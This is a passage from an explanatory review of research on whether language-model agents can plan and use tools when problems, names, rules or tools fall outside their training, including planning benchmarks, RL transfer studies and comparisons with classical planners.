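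Writing out intermediate steps makes small models less dependent on coverage but doesn't remove the dependence. When Chang and colleagues trained models to write the intermediate results, the exponent for three-step tasks fell from 2.58 to 1.76, but the models still had difficulty with inputs that act by two routes. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models were almost perfect on new sequences of the same length as those in training, but did worse as module coverage shifted. These models wrote a fixed series of results and weren't trained to check their work or try another approach, so they may be a poor guide to frontier models that do both.

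An agent can't work out a fact that its training data and prompt neither state nor imply. If an airline starts allowing only one change per ticket, the agent has to read the new policy or discover the rule by trying a second change. Learning by trial and error also requires actions that the agent can reverse, unlike the ticket change in the Lisbon trip.

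## How much does performance change when training covers less or more?

Most of the models behind the theory were trained from scratch, so researchers knew everything in their training data. An agent starts from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, and outsiders rarely know what that text contained. Researchers can still choose which problems, tools or environments go into any further training, then test the model on others. But they can't rule out that the original text included something similar to what they test.

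### Ten planning domains and two new ones

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, report the sharpest contrast. They generated 4,000 problems in each of ten PDDL domains, including Blocksworld and others involving ferries, parking and satellites. A conventional planner solved each problem, and VAL checked the plans. They used 80% of the problems for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each example gave the domain's rules, the problem and the plan, with no reasoning between the problem and the plan.

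After fine-tuning, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the ten domains used in training, but for none of 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase. Before fine-tuning, valid plans were so rare that Belcamino and colleagues decided against starting reinforcement learning (RL) from the original model, so fine-tuning had created most of the model's ability in the ten domains.

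The prompt gave the model the full rules of each new domain. When it failed, its plans still used the right format and the right kinds of object, and they seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model could mostly tell which actions were allowed, but it couldn't do the planning needed to choose the ones that led to the goal.

Zero successes out of 500 is strong evidence that the true success rate on Rover and Briefcase is below 1%, since a 1% rate would be very unlikely to produce 500 failures. It is much weaker evidence about new domains in general, because it covers only two.

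The average also combines very different results from the training domains. The model trained on thousands of examples from each domain, the same number for each, and solved every test problem in two of them but only 56% in Parking and 16% in Satellite.

### Changing the names, the format and the reward

Belcamino and colleagues trained three variants to find out what the model had learned. For one, they replaced meaningful names with arbitrary ones, such as "a_0" for an action, while keeping the structure of the problem (obfuscation). The names changed from problem to problem. The share of valid plans in the ten domains fell to 71.4%, and they take this as evidence that the model relied on the meanings of words.

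One domain, Maintenance, accounts for 9.8 of the 11.5 points lost, because its success rate fell from 98% to zero. Across the other nine domains, the average fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%, and Blocksworld rose from 90% to 100%. These results suggest that the model hardly relied on the names in most domains. It must have been using the structure of the problems, yet it still solved no problems in the two new domains.

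Another variant removed timestamps and brackets from the plans without changing the actions. The average fell to 72.2%, again because of a few domains. Blocksworld dropped from 90% to 4% and Floor-tile from 100% to 73%, while the other eight improved slightly on average. But Blocksworld had also swung from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over three rounds of ordinary training. Belcamino and colleagues trained each variant only once, so a collapse in a single domain could equally be due to unstable training or to sensitivity to format.

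The last variant used RL with rewards from VAL. A valid plan earned 1 point, a plan that ran but missed the goal earned 0.1, and a plan that broke a precondition lost 0.1. RL raised the share of problems solved from 51.9%, the score of the partly trained model it started from, to 80.1% within half a round, and the final score was 78.1%. Satellite improved to 34%, Parking fell to 14%, and the new domains stayed at zero.

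This reward doesn't favour copying the planner's solutions, so imitation alone can't explain the failure on new domains. But the model trained only on the same ten domains, so it couldn't discover plans for Rover or Briefcase during training.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran a similar test on agents that act step by step. They used RL to train each model in one of five text environments, then tested it in all five. In WebShop the agent shops on a simulated website, in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine, and in TextCraft it makes items as in the game Minecraft. In ALFWorld it does household tasks, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. The table shows changes in score, out of 100, for a model with 7 billion parameters.

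| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other four | Best result elsewhere | Worst result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | BabyAI, +5.9 | SearchQA, −1.6 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | BabyAI, +12.2 | ALFWorld, −2.4 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | BabyAI, +11.0 | SearchQA, +1.0 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | TextCraft, +5.6 | WebShop, −18.3 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | WebShop, +18.5 | ALFWorld, −9.8 |

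Training in one environment raised scores by an average of 41.5 points in that environment and 3.4 points in each of the others. An evaluator who tested only in the training environment would overstate the improvement in other environments about twelvefold.

Training carried over much better to harder tasks in a familiar environment. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones according to how often the original 7B model solved them. Training on only the easy WebShop tasks raised the score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, and training on the hard tasks themselves raised it only slightly more, to 81.4. The difficulty of the training tasks mattered more in TextCraft, where the score on hard tasks rose from 16.0 to 47.4 after easy training and to 57.3 after hard training.

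Some of the skills that carried over were not planning skills. The gain on WebShop after SearchQA training seems to come from better searching. In one example, the original agent pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained agent searched for the important details and then picked the right product. This is closer to the tool-calling part of the Lisbon trip than to working out the cost of an extra hotel night.

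Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. If the effect can reverse with model size, a developer can't predict it from the environments alone.

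Training directly on a second environment was more reliable. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model on WebShop and then on TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly higher than after training on TextCraft alone. Its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training on all five environments one after another gave roughly the same results as training on a mix of them.

### Why Sokoban may be better practice than housework

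When developers can't train an agent in the environment where people will use it, they have to choose a substitute. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, proposes that two properties of a training environment predict transfer better than realism does. The first is state richness, the amount of information in what the agent observes, measured in characters. The second is planning complexity, the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions, measured by the average length of a run.

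The four environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld but is set in a laboratory and has more complicated tasks. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B with RL in one environment at a time. The table shows the changes in success rate, in percentage points.

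| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average run length | Change there | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Every figure in the last column is negative, so a good training environment in this study is one that lowers performance elsewhere the least. Success on SciWorld started at 18.0% and fell to 13.0% after training on Sokoban, a box puzzle, and to 10.0% after training on ALFWorld, which is more realistic and more similar to SciWorld. This is good evidence against judging a training environment by how realistic it looks. It is weaker evidence that Sokoban is special, because success on SciWorld fell only to 13.8% after WebShop training.

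The measure of planning complexity also depends heavily on how often the starting model failed, because Liu and colleagues count every failed run as 50 steps, the maximum. The starting model solved about 14% of Sokoban puzzles, so failures contribute roughly 43 of the 44 steps in the average, and the solved puzzles must have averaged only about seven steps. The four environments rank in the same order by this measure as by the starting model's failure rate, and a model can fail for many reasons other than poor planning. With only four environments, many other properties would fit the results too, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

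A more direct test of state richness added irrelevant text to what the agent observed during training. An ALFWorld room, for instance, might contain a monitor showing a shopping page. Agents trained on WebShop with the added text averaged 17.7% success in the other environments, compared with 13.3% for agents trained without it and 18.0% for the starting model. The added text helped less in ALFWorld training (from 16.8% to 17.9%) and Sokoban training (from 22.3% to 23.6%). The agents probably learned to ignore distractions rather than to plan better.

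Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains in other environments, while Liu and colleagues found losses. One likely reason is that the later RL undid some of what the Llama model had gained from earlier training. The model had been unable to do anything useful in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues had first given it some RL in WebShop, then fine-tuned it on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld.

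Fine-tuning on examples from an environment before RL helped the model retain its performance there during later training elsewhere, but performance dropped more in environments the examples left out. After RL in WebShop, success on ALFWorld, which the examples covered, fell from 25.8% to 10.8% without the fine-tuning and from 21.9% to 17.0% with it. On Sokoban, which the examples left out, success held steady without the fine-tuning (12.5% to 12.8%) but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it.

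### More examples or more kinds of tool?

Developers of tool-using agents can widen training coverage by adding examples, tools or whole environments. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared adding examples with adding tools in *DIVE*. Their software runs real tools, then has a language model write a question that the results can answer, so every task is solvable and has a known answer. They built training tasks from 373 tools in finance, medicine, biology and academic research, plus general tools such as web search.

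They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different selections and tested it on nine outside benchmarks. The table averages the ten scores that these benchmarks produce.

| Training data | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.2 |
| Web search and browsing only | 12,000 | 21.5 |
| Web search and browsing only | 48,000 | 22.7 |
| Finance | 12,000 | 21.9 |
| Finance | 48,000 | 27.0 |
| Finance and medicine | 12,000 | 26.7 |
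| Finance, medicine and biology | 12,000 | 28.4 |
| All four fields | 12,000 | 29.9 |
| All four fields | 48,000 | 31.8 |

Increasing the number of search examples from 12,000 to 48,000 added 1.2 points. Keeping the total at 12,000 but including three more fields added 8.0 points, and the resulting model matched or beat the one trained on 48,000 search examples on every benchmark. Each new field added less than the one before (4.8 points for medicine, 1.7 for biology and 1.5 for academic research), though the gains might have been different if the fields had been added in another order.

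Extra examples did help in finance, where going from 12,000 to 48,000 added 5.1 points, perhaps because each task came with its own selection from 174 tools. The search examples always used the same two tools, so adding more mainly gave more practice at one routine.

The larger training sets also probably didn't give the model four times as much training, though they did give it more variety to draw on. Every run lasted 300 steps, and Chen and colleagues give a batch size of 64, which amounts to 19,200 examples. A run with 48,000 available would therefore have used fewer than half of them, unless the software packed several examples into each place in the batch.

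The "outside" benchmarks also differed in how far they were from the training. Three of the ten scores come from finance and one from medicine, both of which the training covered. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, is further away. The model scored 10.8% on it before fine-tuning, 10.9% after 12,000 finance examples and 12.5% after 12,000 from all four fields. Training on 48,000 search examples lowered the score to 4.2%. Adding RL to the full fine-tuning raised it to 18.3%, so some of the ability transferred, but far less than the average implies.

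To vary the style of the training tasks, the software used sample questions from 22 existing benchmarks, including GAIA, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam, which Chen and colleagues also used as tests. The samples didn't include answers, but they could have made the training tasks resemble the test tasks. A stricter experiment would have left those three benchmarks out of the samples.

### Adding whole environments

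*ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) built 422 simulated environments with 4,438 tools and trained Qwen3-8B on subsets of them by reinforcement learning. Training on the first 100 environments raised the model's accuracy on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard from 28.9% to 35.0%. The other 322 added only 2.5 points.

By contrast, the score on τ²-bench, the customer service test, stayed between 27% and 28% with up to 200 environments, rose to 32.1% with 300, and barely changed after that. The third hundred environments may have contained something that customer service requires, or the increase may be partly due to chance. Adding environments also added training tasks, so this experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

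*ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only 85 environments, with 842 tools and 2,575 training conversations. It reports diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step adds 25 environments and the second adds 10, so the first would help more even if every environment were equally valuable.

On τ²-bench, the effect of training varied by domain. After training, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 32.0% to 44.0% on airline tasks, stayed at about 43% on retail tasks, and fell from 21.9% to 13.2% on telecom tasks. The average rose by 1.4 points, which doesn't show the large gain or the large loss. The training environments covered travel and commerce, among other areas, but had no telecom category. That gap may explain the drop, though the telecom tasks may also be unusual in other ways.

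The number of training environments does not reliably predict performance. Xu and colleagues compared their Qwen3-4B model with two rivals on the multi-turn part of the Function Calling Leaderboard. Theirs scored 48.5% after training in 85 environments, against 45.0% for a rival trained in 191 and 40.8% for one trained in 526. Among 8B models, the rival trained in 191 environments came out ahead.

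Readers also can't combine the two studies into a single curve, because their starting scores differ. For Qwen3-8B before any further training, Zhou and colleagues report 28.9% on that test, while Xu and colleagues report 41.3%. The latter is higher than the 37.5% that Zhou and colleagues reached after training on all 422 environments. Differences in how the two groups ran the test evidently affected the score more than that training did.

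### A network that plans on larger boards

There is good evidence that a learned planner can go beyond its training examples. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used RL to train a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one move to the next, on 900,000 Sokoban levels. Each level had a 10×10 grid and four boxes. The network has 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny compared with a language model.

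Taufeeque and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple models that read information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted which way the boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so they edited the internal state to change the predicted direction of a box. The network's behaviour changed to match in about 49% of cases. When they tried all the alternative directions, at least one worked without getting the box stuck in 82.5% of cases. Researchers can therefore look inside this small network and find a plan that guides what it does.

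The plan also improved when the network had more time to compute. Six extra steps of computation before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels where placing the first box too early could block the rest, the network tended to make that mistake unless it had the extra time. During ordinary play, it sometimes walked in circles before making a move, and its plan changed faster while it circled.

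The network's final layer accepts only a 10×10 grid. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with probes, the rest of the network could solve much larger levels, including one of 13×17. So its planning didn't depend on training on levels of that size.

The network's design helps to explain this. It applies the same weights to every square, so what it learns about pushing a box in one corner also applies everywhere else. A larger board has more squares, but the same moves, pieces and kind of goal. Taufeeque and colleagues also found no sign, though with low confidence, that the network compares several complete plans and picks the best. It may instead improve a single plan using rules of thumb that suit Sokoban but may not help in other games.

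### Covering rules and covering cases

The results for the Sokoban network and the model that failed on Rover and Briefcase are therefore compatible. Training doesn't need to include a particular problem, or even problems of that size or difficulty, if it covers the same rules, actions and kind of goal. When those change, training improves performance much less reliably and can make it worse. Adding kinds of task that resemble the ones people will set helps more than adding cases of a kind already covered.

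Thousands of rebookings at one airline may therefore prepare the travel agent for new cities, dates and prices there, but may not prepare it for an airline with different change rules, even if it can read those rules. The plans for Rover and Briefcase suggest that it could fail by obeying every rule without getting the traveller to Lisbon.

That prediction is for small models. The language models in these experiments have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and their further training covered between one and a few hundred environments. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that a general ability to plan might appear only after training on far more than ten domains. Their model also wrote its plans without reasoning first. Liu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning during RL was important for preserving performance in other environments, even when it didn't improve performance in the training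 environment.

Frontier models are larger, reason at length and have much broader training. They may have learned a way of planning that works under unfamiliar rules, or their training may cover so many sets of rules that few benchmarks fall outside it. Either would produce high scores, and experiments on small models can't show which is true.

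## Can frontier models plan when the problem is disguised or new?

One way to test whether a model is planning or relying on very broad training is to change a problem so that remembering it helps less but solving it takes the same planning. The simplest such change is to rename everything in the problem.

### Blocksworld under other names

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group did this with Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but disguises the words. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", putting down becomes "succumb" and stacking becomes "overcome". A block that sits on another "craves" it. The six-action plan for the three blocks becomes: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. A second version uses random strings of letters and digits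 instead of misleading words.

The prompt still gives every rule, so a model that works out what each action does has all the information it needs. Early models almost always failed. An earlier paper, also called *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), reports that GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems with misleading names and one of 600 with random names. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, but only 26 with misleading names and 12 with random ones. They concluded that its success on the ordinary version more likely came from pattern matching than from reasoning.

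The group came to argue that language models can't plan by themselves. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) applies that conclusion only to ordinary language models, which it describes as doing approximate retrieval, and treats large reasoning models (LRMs) separately. One of the first LRMs, from OpenAI's o1 family, solved 247 of the 600 problems with misleading names, taking an average of 82 seconds per problem. Fast Downward, a classical planner (a program that searches for a plan using the formal rules), solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

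GPT-4's collapse is good evidence that it depended on familiar words, but it doesn't show how it used them. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced progressively more of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. An older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, solved 27 with the ordinary names, 19 with half replaced and 16 with all replaced. The structure of each problem and the length of its shortest plan stayed the same, so the renaming must have caused most of the drop.

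But some of those failures may have been only errors in naming actions. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a fine-tuned model that answered disguised problems with ordinary Blocksworld actions, which often formed a plan that could run. Debnath and colleagues count any action name from outside the renamed problem as a failure. That is the right rule for an agent that has to call real tools, but it means a fall in the score doesn't always reflect worse planning.

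### The dispute over longer puzzles

In June 2025, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) extended the case against models' planning ability to reasoning models. It kept the puzzles' original names but made the problems bigger. The four puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a game of swapping checkers, and River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Beyond a certain size, which differed by puzzle and model, accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they were well below their output limit.

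In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) attributed the models' reported failures to the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original study scored models on such cases. Lawsen also argued that models deliberately cut long answers short, and that several could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

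The first objection is correct, and the revised Apple paper includes only cases with fewer than six pairs. Lawsen adds that models got zero for correctly recognising that a problem was impossible, but does not say how often they did so. The second objection is weaker. A solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate of ten per move, and the models had up to 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before the models reached the token limit. The program shows that a model knows the general method, but that method is in many textbooks, and Lawsen describes the test as preliminary.

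Shojaee and colleagues also gave models the algorithm for two of the puzzles, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this supports Sinha and colleagues' reply that models make mistakes while carrying out a correct plan. The result shows very little for the checkers game, because the algorithm in the prompt is only to try every move and back up from dead ends. That can take far more work than writing out the 24-move solution for four checkers a side.

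*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Small errors adding up could also explain this result, because shorter answers don't reduce the total number of moves that must all be right.

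On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, an 11-move puzzle that the models in the Apple study had mostly failed. It also solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version is long but easy, because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, by repeating the same two moves. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

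### Frontier models against classical planners

The strongest evidence that language models can plan comes from planning researchers. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated with models from 2026, uses 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These are much harder than PlanBench's problems. PlanBench's usual Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps.

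Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the plan. Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem. LAMA is a common baseline, and the other two each won a track of the 2023 competition. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string and ran the models again. Classical planners don't use the meaning of names, so renaming doesn't change their results.

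| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Like earlier models, GPT-4.1 had modest success that disappeared when the names were disguised. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with disguised names and finished three problems behind the best planner, so its score did not depend mainly on the original wording.

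Several of the plans also had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for Miconic, a domain about moving passengers by elevator. One plan doesn't show how often GPT-5 gets such long plans right, but it does show that the model doesn't always break down after 50 moves.

It is less clear that language models now beat classical planners than that they can produce valid plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu in four domains and fewer in the other four. The planners also have different strengths, so using the best one for each domain would solve at least 253 problems, eight more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

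Planners also need far fewer computing resources. They use one processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned at much greater length when the names were random and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may have caused it to fail some disguised problems.

A cheaper approach is to have a language model write a planner once, then run that program on every problem in the domain. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-4o for an average of $1.82 per domain. The finished programs took about half a second per problem, and their plans were nearly as short as those of leading planners. However, the program, rather than the language model, does the planning for each new problem.

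Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, so these results are a lower bound on what frontier models can do. Newer planning studies don't necessarily test newer models. For example, Debnath and colleagues' October 2026 study used a model much weaker than GPT-5.

### What random names leave in place

A renamed problem keeps its structure, so a model can still recognise it. Corrêa and colleagues read the Gemini models' reasoning and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the domain. For example, it identified a grid with objects to push as Sokoban, although every word had changed. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never the other four.

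| Domain | Recognised when disguised | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Yes | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Yes | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | No | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | No | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | No | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | No | 30 | 45 | 44 |

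When the problems were disguised, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven of the 104 it had solved in the first group and seven of the 141 it had solved in the second. It should have lost far more in the domains it didn't recognise if it relied mainly on recognising old problems. This is good evidence that it could solve disguised problems without first identifying the domain.

The evidence has two weaknesses. A model may draw on something familiar without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the differences are small for a test with one attempt per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems when the names were random, even though random names give no obvious help there, so a difference that small can probably arise by chance.

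GPT-5 lost much more, falling from 73 solved problems to 43 in the four domains that Gemini recognised and from 132 to 109 in the other four. The first group includes Blocksworld and Sokoban, probably the best known of the eight, so GPT-5 may have relied more on familiar names there, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

A model can also produce a valid plan by following a fixed procedure. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom up. This always works, and it avoids the mistake of putting B on C while C still sits on A. The strategy is sensible, and choosing it takes some understanding of the problem. But once a model knows it, adding 400 blocks makes the plan longer without requiring the model to look further ahead.

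### New problems, new names and new rules

New names are a different kind of distribution shift from new problems or new rules. If an airline relabelled every function in its booking system, a travel agent could match the new labels to the old ones and keep using the same method. That method might not work if the airline changed its rules.

Corrêa and colleagues tested new problems and new names, but not new domains. All eight domains had been public since the 2023 competition or earlier, so any model could have seen their rules, sample problems and solutions in training. A model that can handle new names may still fail on new rules. The 1.7-billion-parameter model that Belcamino and colleagues trained relied little on names in most of its ten domains, yet it solved no problems in two others.

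*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tests models on two new domains written for the study. In one, an agent assigns traffic to computer servers with limited capacity. In the other, it places hospital patients in suitable beds, and each transfer leaves a dirty bed behind. The models read the rules in ordinary English, and the plan validator VAL checked their plans against a PDDL version that the models did not see.

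The new domains were not systematically harder for the models than Blocksworld and two other classic domains. This is encouraging, but it may be partly because the shortest plans that solved the new problems had 2 to 11 actions, while those for the classic problems had up to 63. Each domain also had only eight solvable problems. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, none trained to reason at length.

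Ten of the 50 problems had no solution. Across all models and methods, only 32 of 360 attempts at these problems ended with the answer that no plan existed. Just one of 1,440 attempts at the solvable problems wrongly ended with that answer. The low rate on unsolvable problems is a reason to doubt Lawsen's suggestion that models failed the impossible River Crossing cases because they recognized that those cases were impossible, though reasoning models may be better at this.

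The same models did worse when they had to act step by step. The best result was 31 of 40 solvable problems when models wrote a complete plan, and 16 of 40 when they acted through tools and the first illegal action ended the attempt. Agents with tools usually chose one action at a time, and they checked the current state before only 7% of their actions. They could have read the task, written the whole plan and then carried it out, so the setting itself didn't make the problems harder.

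### Games with hidden rules

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed the 20 text games in *Learn2Play Bench* to test current models on rules they could not have learned in training. The instructions leave out the rules. The agent sees a goal and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover how the game works by playing it several times. Some rules contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents played most games five times and the five hardest ten times, and repeated each set of attempts from scratch three times.

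Current models learn in these games. When all models used the same harness, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, averaging 61.0, and its average rose by 23 points between the early and late rounds. GPT-6 Astra averaged 56.1 and GPT-5 Mini 22.3. The harness mattered about as much as the model. GPT-5.6-SOL averaged 41.1 in OpenCode, the shared harness, and 54.8 in Codex, OpenAI's own.

Li and colleagues report that the best human players reached higher peak scores than any agent, 84.3 against 81.8 for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's harness. But the human figure takes the best of 21 to 30 students in each game, which raises it by selecting the luckiest or most skilled player, while the agent's figure averages three sets of attempts. Averaged over all rounds, the same top players scored 53.5, below the agent's 62.3. The comparison shows that some people find better strategies in some games, but it provides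 little evidence of how a typical person would do.

In half the games, the characters, objects or layout changed from round to round while the rules stayed the same. Li and colleagues compared these games with versions in which nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per round in the unchanging versions and by 2.2 in the changing ones. Claude Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.1 points per round to 3.5. In one game about pleasing a boss, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 went back to testing preferences with each new boss.

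A low score in these games can mean that an agent never found the rules, so the scores don't measure planning alone. The records of play sometimes show whether an agent failed to find the rules or failed to plan. In *Haunted Inn*, the player assigns guests to rooms, and each guest has taboos that make some rooms unsafe. During one run, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated the relevant taboos, then gave each guest the first room that suited them and had no safe room left for a later arrival. A recent model that knew the rules had made the same greedy choice as in the Lisbon trip. In the next round it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options, but an agent can correct its mistake this way only if it gets another try.

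## Does tool use hold up when tools, feedback and rules change?

Claude Opus 5 could correct its mistake in *Haunted Inn* because the rules stayed the same between rounds. The tools a working agent depends on are less stable. Suppliers rename functions, change their outputs, take services offline and add new conditions. An agent can handle many of these changes by reading carefully and keeping its plan, so a test of planning needs changes that make the old plan fail.

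| What changes | Example from the Lisbon trip | Does the agent need a new plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Names and descriptions | The airline renames its change function | No, it only has to match the new name to the old job |
| Returned data | The hotel's price is out of date | Usually not, but it has to notice and check again |
| Failures | The airline's system times out, or closes for the day | Not if a retry works, but a permanent failure requires another route |
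| Dependencies between tools | The hotel won't quote for an extra night until it has the new flight number | Yes, if the old order of calls no longer works |
| The whole domain | The agent books hospital appointments instead of travel | Only if the new tasks have a different structure |

These categories can overlap. If a familiar function now does something else, according to its new description, the agent has to read that description and may also have to find another way to the goal.

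### Twelve tools and a ring of lookups

OpenAgent, a study that Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests all five kinds of change on one small model. Its sandbox has 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, with invented names and phone numbers so that the model can't answer from memory. One tool turns a name into coordinates, another turns coordinates into a phone number, and a third turns a phone number back into a name. To find the coordinates for a phone number, the agent therefore has to look up the name first. Other tools return districts, categories, distances and ticket prices, and the tasks take one to six calls.

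Lv and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 tasks and tested them on 880 others involving different places. They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clean solutions and the other by reinforcement learning (RL), based mostly on whether its final answer was right. They then changed the test in ways that training had not included, and sorted the changes into four tiers: perception (reading requests and tool definitions), interaction (responding to feedback), reasoning (following new rules and dependencies) and internalisation (recognising impossible tasks and working in a new domain).

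The table shows the share of the 880 tasks that each model solved. Where the researchers changed one tool at a time, it gives the average over three tools. These averages include tasks that didn't need the changed tool, so they understate the effect on tasks that did.

| Change in the test | New plan? | No further training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Tool name becomes a random code | No | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
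| Familiar tool gets a new purpose, and another does its old job | Different tool | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| Results arrive in another format | No | 29.3% | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| Error message gives a corrected value | No | 29.5% | 57.6% | 83.7% |
| Error message names a substitute tool | Different tool | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Error message doesn't name the substitute | Different tool | 22.2% | 55.3% | 67.7% |
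| Tool returns nothing, but a substitute exists | Different tool | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Medical facilities, with the same links between tools | No | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |
| Ring of lookups runs backwards | Yes | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

The RL model did better than the SFT model in every row. Its score fell about 5 points when a tool's name became a random code, compared with 17 for the SFT model. It fell only 4 points in the new medical domain, but the medical tools matched the original ones one for one, so the old plans still worked under new names.

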